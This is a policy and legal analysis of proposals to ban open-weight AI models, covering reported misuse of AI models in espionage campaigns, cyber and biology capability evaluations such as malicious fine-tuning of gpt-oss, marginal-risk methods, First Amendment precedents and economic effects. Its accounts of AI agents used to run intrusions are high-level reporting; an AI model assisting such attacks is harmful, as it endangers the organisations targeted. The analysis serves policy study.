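But monitoring does not always stop an attack. NDTV describes a small Chinese company that sells hacking tools and used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, seeking help with software to decrypt an employee's Signal messages. Outside researchers discovered this from screenshots on a public shared drive. TeamT5 also found that a hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

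A restriction could even reduce monitoring. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that it would push people away from services that outsiders can audit, toward private copies and offshore providers. The paper cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But office workers ignoring company rules is weak evidence of what criminals would do under a national ban. An attacker who cares about secrecy would probably choose a private copy even without a ban.

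### How much open models help attackers

The evidence that open models give attackers real help was fairly weak in 2025 and is much stronger now. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a good record of the earlier evidence, because the company tried to measure the worst that someone could do with the model. In these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

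The extra training helped most in biology. The altered model beat the expert baseline on one set of written questions but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

The training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model stayed below the "High" capability threshold, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

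These results may understate what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small sets of training tasks and simple tools, and that some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

Open models have improved a great deal since then. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack once in July 2026, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, had completed six fewer steps on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. OpenAI used different simulated networks in 2025, so the results do not measure the improvement exactly.

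Open models have also been catching up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 five times on each of 70 separate hacking tasks. The model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was almost seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

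Simulated attacks are easier than real ones in some ways. The 32-step network had no staff defending it, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The security company Irregular also gave Kimi K3 a harder set of tasks, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports useful progress but no verified solutions.

Based partly on K3's poor results at building exploits, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. It contrasts those results with a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with top hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But Brockman was responding to the launch of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities, so K3's weaknesses are a poor guide to that model.

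### Attacks with DeepSeek's model

The best-documented case of attackers using a Chinese open-weight model at scale comes from an October 29, 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike, an espionage group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organizations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, defense and nuclear energy, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

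The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers were active inside nine organizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases.

A human operator set the goals and stepped in for important decisions, while the AI agents chose and ran commands. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a person at a keyboard typically ran up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The attackers used familiar techniques. They got into one Greek government body with keys from a 2022 file, and the organization had probably never replaced those keys.

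The campaign is good evidence that AI models help attackers, but it does not show that open weights helped. The Vanguard USA does not make clear whether the group ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model or paid for the hosted service. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have logged the requests and suspended the account, and keeping the weights private would have changed nothing. iTnews also reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

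DeepSeek's price may have mattered as much as its openness. One of the intrusions used about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models. At those rates, the intrusion would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,200 with Opus. The comparison is rough because prices depend on the version and on how much text the model writes. A state-backed group could afford either, but the difference adds up over 200 targets.

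TeamT5 saw a similar pattern, reporting in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. Its researchers could not always identify the model, but they found that DeepSeek was popular because it performs well, costs little, has weak safeguards and is easy to customize. They had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Comparing attacks before and after the groups adopted AI cannot show how much of the increase AI caused.

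In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security practitioner Joshua Saxe doubts that better models give attackers much that they lack. Saxe was writing in June 2026 about the withdrawal of Anthropic's closed models, but the argument also applies to open models. In Saxe's experience, testers hired to break into a company nearly always succeed because organizations have years of unfixed security problems, so attackers can usually get in when they want to. If a shortage of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused an obvious surge in successful attacks, but Saxe saw none.

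The Vapor Panda campaign supports part of this argument. The attackers achieved a lot with old keys and known techniques, so a shortage of new vulnerabilities was not holding them back. But they gained speed, and one operator could pursue many more targets at once. An attacker who already knows how to break in may still be short of time and skilled staff, and Saxe's argument about vulnerabilities does not address that.

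CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. These figures are newer than Saxe's essay and show that attackers are adopting agents quickly. They weaken the claim that there has been no surge, but they don't prove that the total number of break-ins rose, because attackers might otherwise have carried out some of these attacks by hand. Saxe promised to support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever justified it.

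### Whether attack outruns defense

Attackers in cybersecurity have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to guard against every possible attack (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang adds that defenders cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools on the systems that most need protection. An attacker can try again when the tool makes a mistake.

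When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. A hospital that updates its systems once a month would be exposed for weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers think the most advanced models are probably adding to the number of published flaws while defenders have less and less time to fix them.

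Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Saxe expects them to gain more than attackers do. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report describes the balance as uncertain and mentions Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025. Zhang cites an early expert poll suggesting that attackers may have the advantage for now. It is therefore still unclear whether hacking will favor attackers over defenders in the long run. Well-staffed organizations may benefit overall while small ones fall further behind.

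The case is stronger in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. Defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

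If Amodei is right about the timing, the lag between closed and open models offers much less protection in biology than in hacking. Six months may be enough to fix the most important software, but it is not enough to develop, manufacture and distribute a new vaccine. Access to the same model would not help defenders much either, because clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery would still be slow.

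The argument is weakest on whether models can give that kind of help. An attacker still needs to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and suppliers can make this harder by screening orders for dangerous DNA sequences, whatever model the attacker has. The published tests measure the danger only indirectly. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

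On the other hand, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Amodei worries about the asymmetry and wants tests before release to settle it. That seems right, since the argument rests on plausible reasoning about a disaster that has not happened. But waiting for such a disaster as proof would be a mistake, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

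### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm expected with it available minus the harm expected without it, given the models and other tools that already exist. A model can be very useful to criminals and still have a low marginal risk if they already have something equally good.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes in six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is and what defenses exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much the release would add to the threat and assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

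The harm that open weights add can vary widely by threat. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so another model that writes them may add little harm. Sexual abuse imagery is a much worse case. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, according to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update. This is some of the clearest evidence that open weights have added to a harm, but the models officials in Washington considered banning in 2026 were mainly language models.

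The answer also depends on who the attacker is. A model that teaches a novice something useful may add nothing for a government laboratory. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker, including their skills, money and time, before running a test. OpenAI did this fairly well for gpt-oss, but many developers describe the attacker only vaguely.

The choice of baseline can also change the result. For its biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that would answer harmful requests. This version represented what attackers could get by tricking the public o3, but they may not have been able to get that much, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The comparison with Chinese models had the opposite bias, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training and so probably underestimated them. On most of the biology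 tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its malicious training, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

If developers measure marginal risk against the previous open model, they can justify a series of releases that together add a lot of danger. Suppose each new model raises the expected harm from some kind of attack by 10%, and everyone considers that acceptable. After ten releases the expected harm is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though each increase was considered acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own paper, and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

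Measuring every release against a fixed date would show how much risk has accumulated, but developers would still not know what to do about it. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, keeping a new one private protects almost nobody. Every developer can truthfully make this argument, and the risk keeps rising. Only a limit that applies to all developers could stop the increase.

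Developers often do not measure the increments. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also cautions that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model for other purposes.

### What this means for a ban

The argument for restriction is strongest for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and has no freely available equivalent. Publishing such a model would probably be a serious mistake. The argument is much weaker for a model with hacking skills as limited as Kimi K3's. Most smaller models have very few drawbacks to weigh against their benefits. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good".

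Even where the argument succeeds, it does not support every kind of ban. Amodei accepts that nobody can withdraw published weights and that their use is very hard to monitor, but he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He thinks such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It also would not address his greater fear, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than America's, since a government could train such a model in secret and never publish it. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

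Anthropic sells closed models and would gain customers from a ban, so Amodei was arguing against the company's immediate commercial interest. But his alternatives, limits on chips and distillation, would also help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors.

Amodei's point about legitimate businesses is right for a hospital or a bank that runs a model for its own work. It applies less well to American cloud companies. Some of their customers may not be legitimate businesses, so a hosting ban could prevent some misuse.

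A ban on publication fits the argument better, but a US ban would leave the stronger Chinese models available, so attackers would lose little. Like MacCarthy, Amodei hopes for cooperation with China, at least on preventing AI-made biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported that by November Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, after Beijing proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

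## Whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. An American court hearing a challenge to a ban on open-weight models would have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. If it isn't, the government would need little more than a reasonable purpose and a statute that authorizes the ban. If it is, the court would have to choose how strict a test the ban must pass, and that choice often decides the case.

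No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) still called the matter unclear at the end of October. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

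### The tests a ban could face

Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing terrorism, and that the law restricts little speech beyond what that interest requires.

Laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny, which means they need only serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) illustrates the difference with public-service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in them would be content-based, while a ban on televising any of them after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

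A prior restraint is a government order or license requirement that stops speech before publication. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment afterwards, because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge it.

It is hard to predict which test a court will choose for a new technology. According to LawAI, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, is considering which test to apply to a California law that requires AI developers to describe their training data.

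### What courts have decided about software

The nearest precedents concern computer code. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and another program converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, developed an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. Federal rules classed strong encryption as a munition, so he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a license first, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. Bernstein sued and won in a district court, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, partly because they gave officials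 almost unlimited discretion. It declined to decide whether object code is speech.

That opinion binds no court, though judges still cite its reasoning, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place, and the case ended on a technicality a few years later.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules so he could post encryption source code on a website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court said intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

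In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, under a copyright law. He had posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated both kinds of code as speech because programmers can use either to communicate with each other, but it upheld an order against posting the program. The law applied because of what the program could make a computer do, so the court used intermediate scrutiny and found that the law met that standard.

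People who persuade a court that code is speech therefore often lose anyway. Mark and Scher report that courts have frequently upheld restrictions on software since *Bernstein*. In one case, a district court let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the defense that code is speech. In a dispute over weights, a developer could cite *Corley* for its treatment of object code, and the government could cite its result.

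### The 2026 ruling on printable guns

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, took a narrower view of when code is speech. The Texas company Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who don't have a gun manufacturer's license. The company sued, along with a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files.

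Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a panel of three that code can be speech but that courts cannot assume it is. Anyone who claims protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose or use gets no protection. The opinion tells courts to examine five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
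- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The judges dismissed the case without deciding whether printable-gun files are speech, because the plaintiffs had not explained what many of the files contained or how anyone used them. The plaintiffs had declined the district court's offer to let them add this information. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, as long as judges find the code expressive enough.

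In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the panel considered the code's function too early. They want courts to treat code as speech whenever it communicates something, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*, and to consider what the code does only when deciding whether a restriction on it is constitutional. They point out that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five factors within two weeks.

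The order of these steps could decide a case about weights. Under *Junger*, the government might have to produce evidence that a ban was justified, while under the Third Circuit's rule a developer could lose before the government had to justify anything. But a developer could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by describing in detail how researchers use its weights to communicate.

In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to take it. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested an answer, and the state filed one on November 25 (Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. They reject most petitions, and half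 of this one is about whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas.

Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, the outcome of a case may depend heavily on where someone sues. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, where *Corley* is binding. Many of the largest American developers are in California, where courts could treat the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion as persuasive at most.

### Whether weights express anything

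The best-known argument against protecting weights is in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Its author, Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor who criticized the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. The essay compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers in the weights mean without running the model or analyzing it with a computer.

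Researchers do learn from weights in this way, so one could reply that weights convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Letting someone take apart a new kind of padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly every object. Rozenshtein also considers a comparison with scientific data, such as raw seismograph output, which is just as hard to read. But people use weights mostly to make a computer do something, and only rarely as a description of the world.

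In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, later applied this reasoning to legislation. They argue that restricting the distribution of dangerous weights regulates what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even for source code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that distributing weights is conduct.

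Mark and Scher agree that weights resemble object code, but they think the algorithms used to train and run models are probably protected. Engineers write those algorithms as text, discuss them with each other and learn them in university courses. On this view, a developer would have a stronger right to publish its training code, or a paper about its methods, than its model's weights. This conclusion helps Mark and Scher's case for restricting the release of dangerous models, although much of their paper is about how such restrictions could fail in court.

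Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, ranking weights above algorithms for protection. Paradis regards algorithms as mostly instructions for doing something, which courts protect less, and a language model's weights as data that represent an enormous collection of human speech. Developers decide what goes into that collection and how much each part should count, which Paradis compares to an editor's work. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive activity.

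Paradis also denies that speech has to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc, and instrumental music has no literal meaning, but a law restricting either would raise First Amendment questions.

The comparison with a disc is weak because a disc player plays the same recording every time, while a language model produces new text that its developer never saw. Paradis admits that a model is far more abstract than a recording, but sees no rule in existing cases that would make this difference matter.

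The argument about editing is better, but it mainly helps developers challenge laws aimed at their editorial choices. If Congress banned models that criticize the government, a court would have good reason to apply strict scrutiny. A limit on models that can break into a company's network has much less to do with which texts the developer selected.

Under current case law, a company that publishes weights so that customers can run them would probably struggle to convince the Third Circuit that the weights are speech. A researcher who publishes altered weights so that colleagues can check a finding would have a better claim, because the purpose is to communicate. Rozenshtein makes a similar allowance for people who distribute weights to make a point, such as protesting against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason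 unrelated to the message and restricted no more expression than necessary.

### The rights of users and readers

People use language models to write, read and do research, so a ban could restrict their speech even if weights are not speech. Rozenshtein accepts this. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is unprotected, and a limit on weights might likewise be unconstitutional if it kept people from using a model.

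Rozenshtein thought this exception would seldom matter, because most people use closed models or reach open ones through a cloud service. Most people could still use some chatbot after a publication ban. But a hosting ban would end cloud access to the models it covered, and a closed service is a poor substitute for someone who wants to alter a model or keep confidential text on their own computer. The users' claim becomes stronger as the government blocks more of these means of access at once.

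Mark and Scher think that courts would probably protect text a person creates with a language model as that person's own speech, but that the model itself would have no rights. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues more broadly that AI output is speech and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may produce. Greg Lukianoff, who leads the free-speech group FIRE, calls models expressive tools in *The online ‘safety’ trap* (The Eternally Radical Idea) and fears that officials with the power to shut them down could use it against models that contradict the government's views.

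American readers also have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held foreign "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The held mail included a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine.

This matters for Chinese models because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. Moonshot probably could not challenge an American ban on Kimi K3 on free-speech grounds, but its American users could, and so could an American company that had fine-tuned the model. Their case would be harder than Lamont's because he wanted to read the magazine itself, while users of a model read the answers it generates. A court would have to decide whether taking away the model restricts reading and writing enough for the First Amendment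 to apply.

### Stopping publication in advance

The government has its heaviest burden when it tries to forbid a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

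In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive*, a political magazine, not to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that freedom of speech could not extend to information that could destroy human life and, with it, that freedom. A newspaper then published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so the decision binds no other court.

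This is the most helpful precedent for anyone who wants to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. But everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while experts often disagree about how dangerous a particular model is. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The way the case ended is also a problem for the government. If a Chinese developer has already published an equivalent model, a judge is unlikely to believe that one more release would cause immediate and irreparable damage.

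Mark and Scher think a licensing system would be easier to defend than an outright ban. They doubt that weights themselves are speech, but conclude that if the First Amendment applies, requiring approval before a developer releases weights would be an administrative prior restraint. A court might decide that weights are speech, or that safety tests restrict what a model can tell its users.

The Supreme Court set the main requirements for systems that license speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials need clear standards and must decide quickly. Applicants must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. Courts relax these requirements when a system does not depend on the content of the speech, as with permits for events in a park.

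### How three possible bans would fare

A ban on publishing any model above some level of general capability would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, if a court treated weights as speech. It would be a prior restraint on American developers, who have speech rights, and would give them no way to win approval. Mark and Scher warn that an outright prohibition comes close to the kind of restraint the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case.

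Such a ban might even fail intermediate scrutiny. It would cover many models that pose little risk, because general capability is a poor measure of danger, as Kimi K3's hacking results showed. The government would also have to show that the ban would reduce the harm in a direct and material way, which is difficult while stronger models remain available from China. The government could reply that developers could still publish their papers and code, but these are not much use to someone who needs the model.

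If the court decided instead that weights are not speech, a general publication ban would probably survive, because the public could still use closed models. A ban on using Chinese models might then be more vulnerable, since its opponents could rely on the rights of users and readers. In a CNBC article carried by Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that trying to ban open Chinese models could raise First Amendment issues.

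The government's best precedent for a ban on Chinese models is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law against the Chinese-owned app. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users was a reason for the law unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

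This concern about data, like the reasons behind the Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, applies more to a hosted service than to downloaded weights. To ban the weights, the government would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws that make the model sabotage its users' code. That justification would be content-neutral, but officials would need evidence for it and would have to explain why a narrower rule, covering government systems and critical infrastructure, was not enough.

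Officials could easily weaken their own case by complaining about what Chinese models say. DeepSeek's R1 declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests or criticize the Chinese Communist Party, as Mark and Scher note. If Congress banned the model for that reason, the ban would be based on viewpoint, and *Lamont* suggests that Americans may choose to receive even foreign propaganda. Even if a court found it constitutional, a ban under IEEPA would also have to fall outside that act's exemption for informational materials.

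A ban on releasing models that fail a safety test would be the easiest to defend, because the government would have evidence about the particular model and developers could still publish models that passed. The outcome could still depend on what the test measured. If it measured whether a model can break into a simulated network, the ban would target what the software does, as the restriction on the DVD program did in *Corley*, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply.

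A biology test is harder to classify, because it measures what the model tells people. Mark and Scher acknowledge that instructions for making a biological weapon are still speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to a rule against models that provide them. They think the government could win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Preventing biological attacks is at least as strong an interest as the one in that case. But the test would have to be specific, since a rule against models that discuss dangerous viruses would also restrict ordinary teaching and research.

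Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. If a license depended on a safety test, the government would have to publish the passing score in advance, decide by a deadline and let developers appeal to a judge. The government would give up some flexibility, but a court would be less likely to strike down the whole system.

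The Commerce Department's confidential letters have few of these protections. If the department used one to stop an American developer from publishing weights, it would be acting without a public standard, and a court that regarded weights as speech would probably object. SAN reports that a company is suing over the order that cut off its access to Anthropic's models in June. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that Anthropic has also won a ruling that the administration violated its First Amendment rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. Both disputes concern a company that keeps its weights private, so neither requires a court to decide whether publishing weights is speech.

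## Competition, research and control of the technology

Courts could uphold a ban on open-weight models even if it were a bad idea. In the summer of 2026, startups, large technology companies and researchers argued that a ban would make AI more expensive, obstruct research and leave a few companies in control of the technology. They also made the separate argument that it would weaken defenders.

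### The essay and letters of 2026

On June 19, almost a month before Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert and the newsletter writer Kevin Xu published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, after many media outlets had turned it down. Lambert and Xu argue that open source has helped education, innovation and competition for decades. As examples, they say that students learned to program without paying a large company, the first version of Facebook ran on open-source software, and Linux ended the dominance of Windows. They describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and open models as the only counterweight to it.

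Most of their evidence is about software. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so it also had to infer the models' value from open-source software and open science.

On July 22, almost 200 founders and companies wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios through the new Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions, and for continued access to "open models already available worldwide", as quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The association's founding members and largest funders are the startup investor Y Combinator, Proton, Replit and Yelp, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026).

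The letter cites a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Nearly half of those who responded used open-weight models to power their products, according to the Atlantic Council, which gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. The survey suggests that open models are common among these startups, but it is weak evidence of how much a ban would hurt. Founders who depend on open models may have been more likely to answer, and Y Combinator's startups are not typical American businesses. The figure also doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones, or companies that would fail without their model from those that could easily switch. It cannot support the prediction by association member Suhail Doshi that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die", reported in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

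Larger companies published their own letter two days later. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 signatories, but Anthropic is not among them.

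The letter's signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accept that companies may have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying of closed models, and want narrow legal measures against it. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still accept limits on Chinese models.

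### What any broad ban would cost

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, partly because many companies can host the same model and compete on price. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Those shares imply that customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. MIT Sloan puts the unclaimed savings at 70%, but notes that OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of world spending on running AI models.

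The same figures also show how few customers had switched. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, but that closed models made the fewest errors. Customers with difficult work may therefore have had good reason to pay more, and open models may have put less pressure on the price of the best closed models than the letters imply.

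These studies use data from 2025, and some customers have since switched to open-weight models. Kilo's *Open Weights Is All You Need* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 79.1% of the text processed through its coding tool in the week of July 20. Kilo's customers are programmers who can easily change models, so they are not typical either.

The competition argument is about control as well as price, because a company that depends on a hosted model is subject to the provider's rules. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's model. A customer who has the weights can keep using them whatever the developer decides. Even a customer who rents an open model can usually switch hosts and keep the same model.

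However, open weights can create a different kind of dependence. If many products use the same few base models, they may all inherit the same flaw, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, warns that this could cause failures in many of them at once.

Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that open weights discourage investment in better models. He says developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). Open models can shorten that period. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came out 64 days after the closed model whose score it reached.

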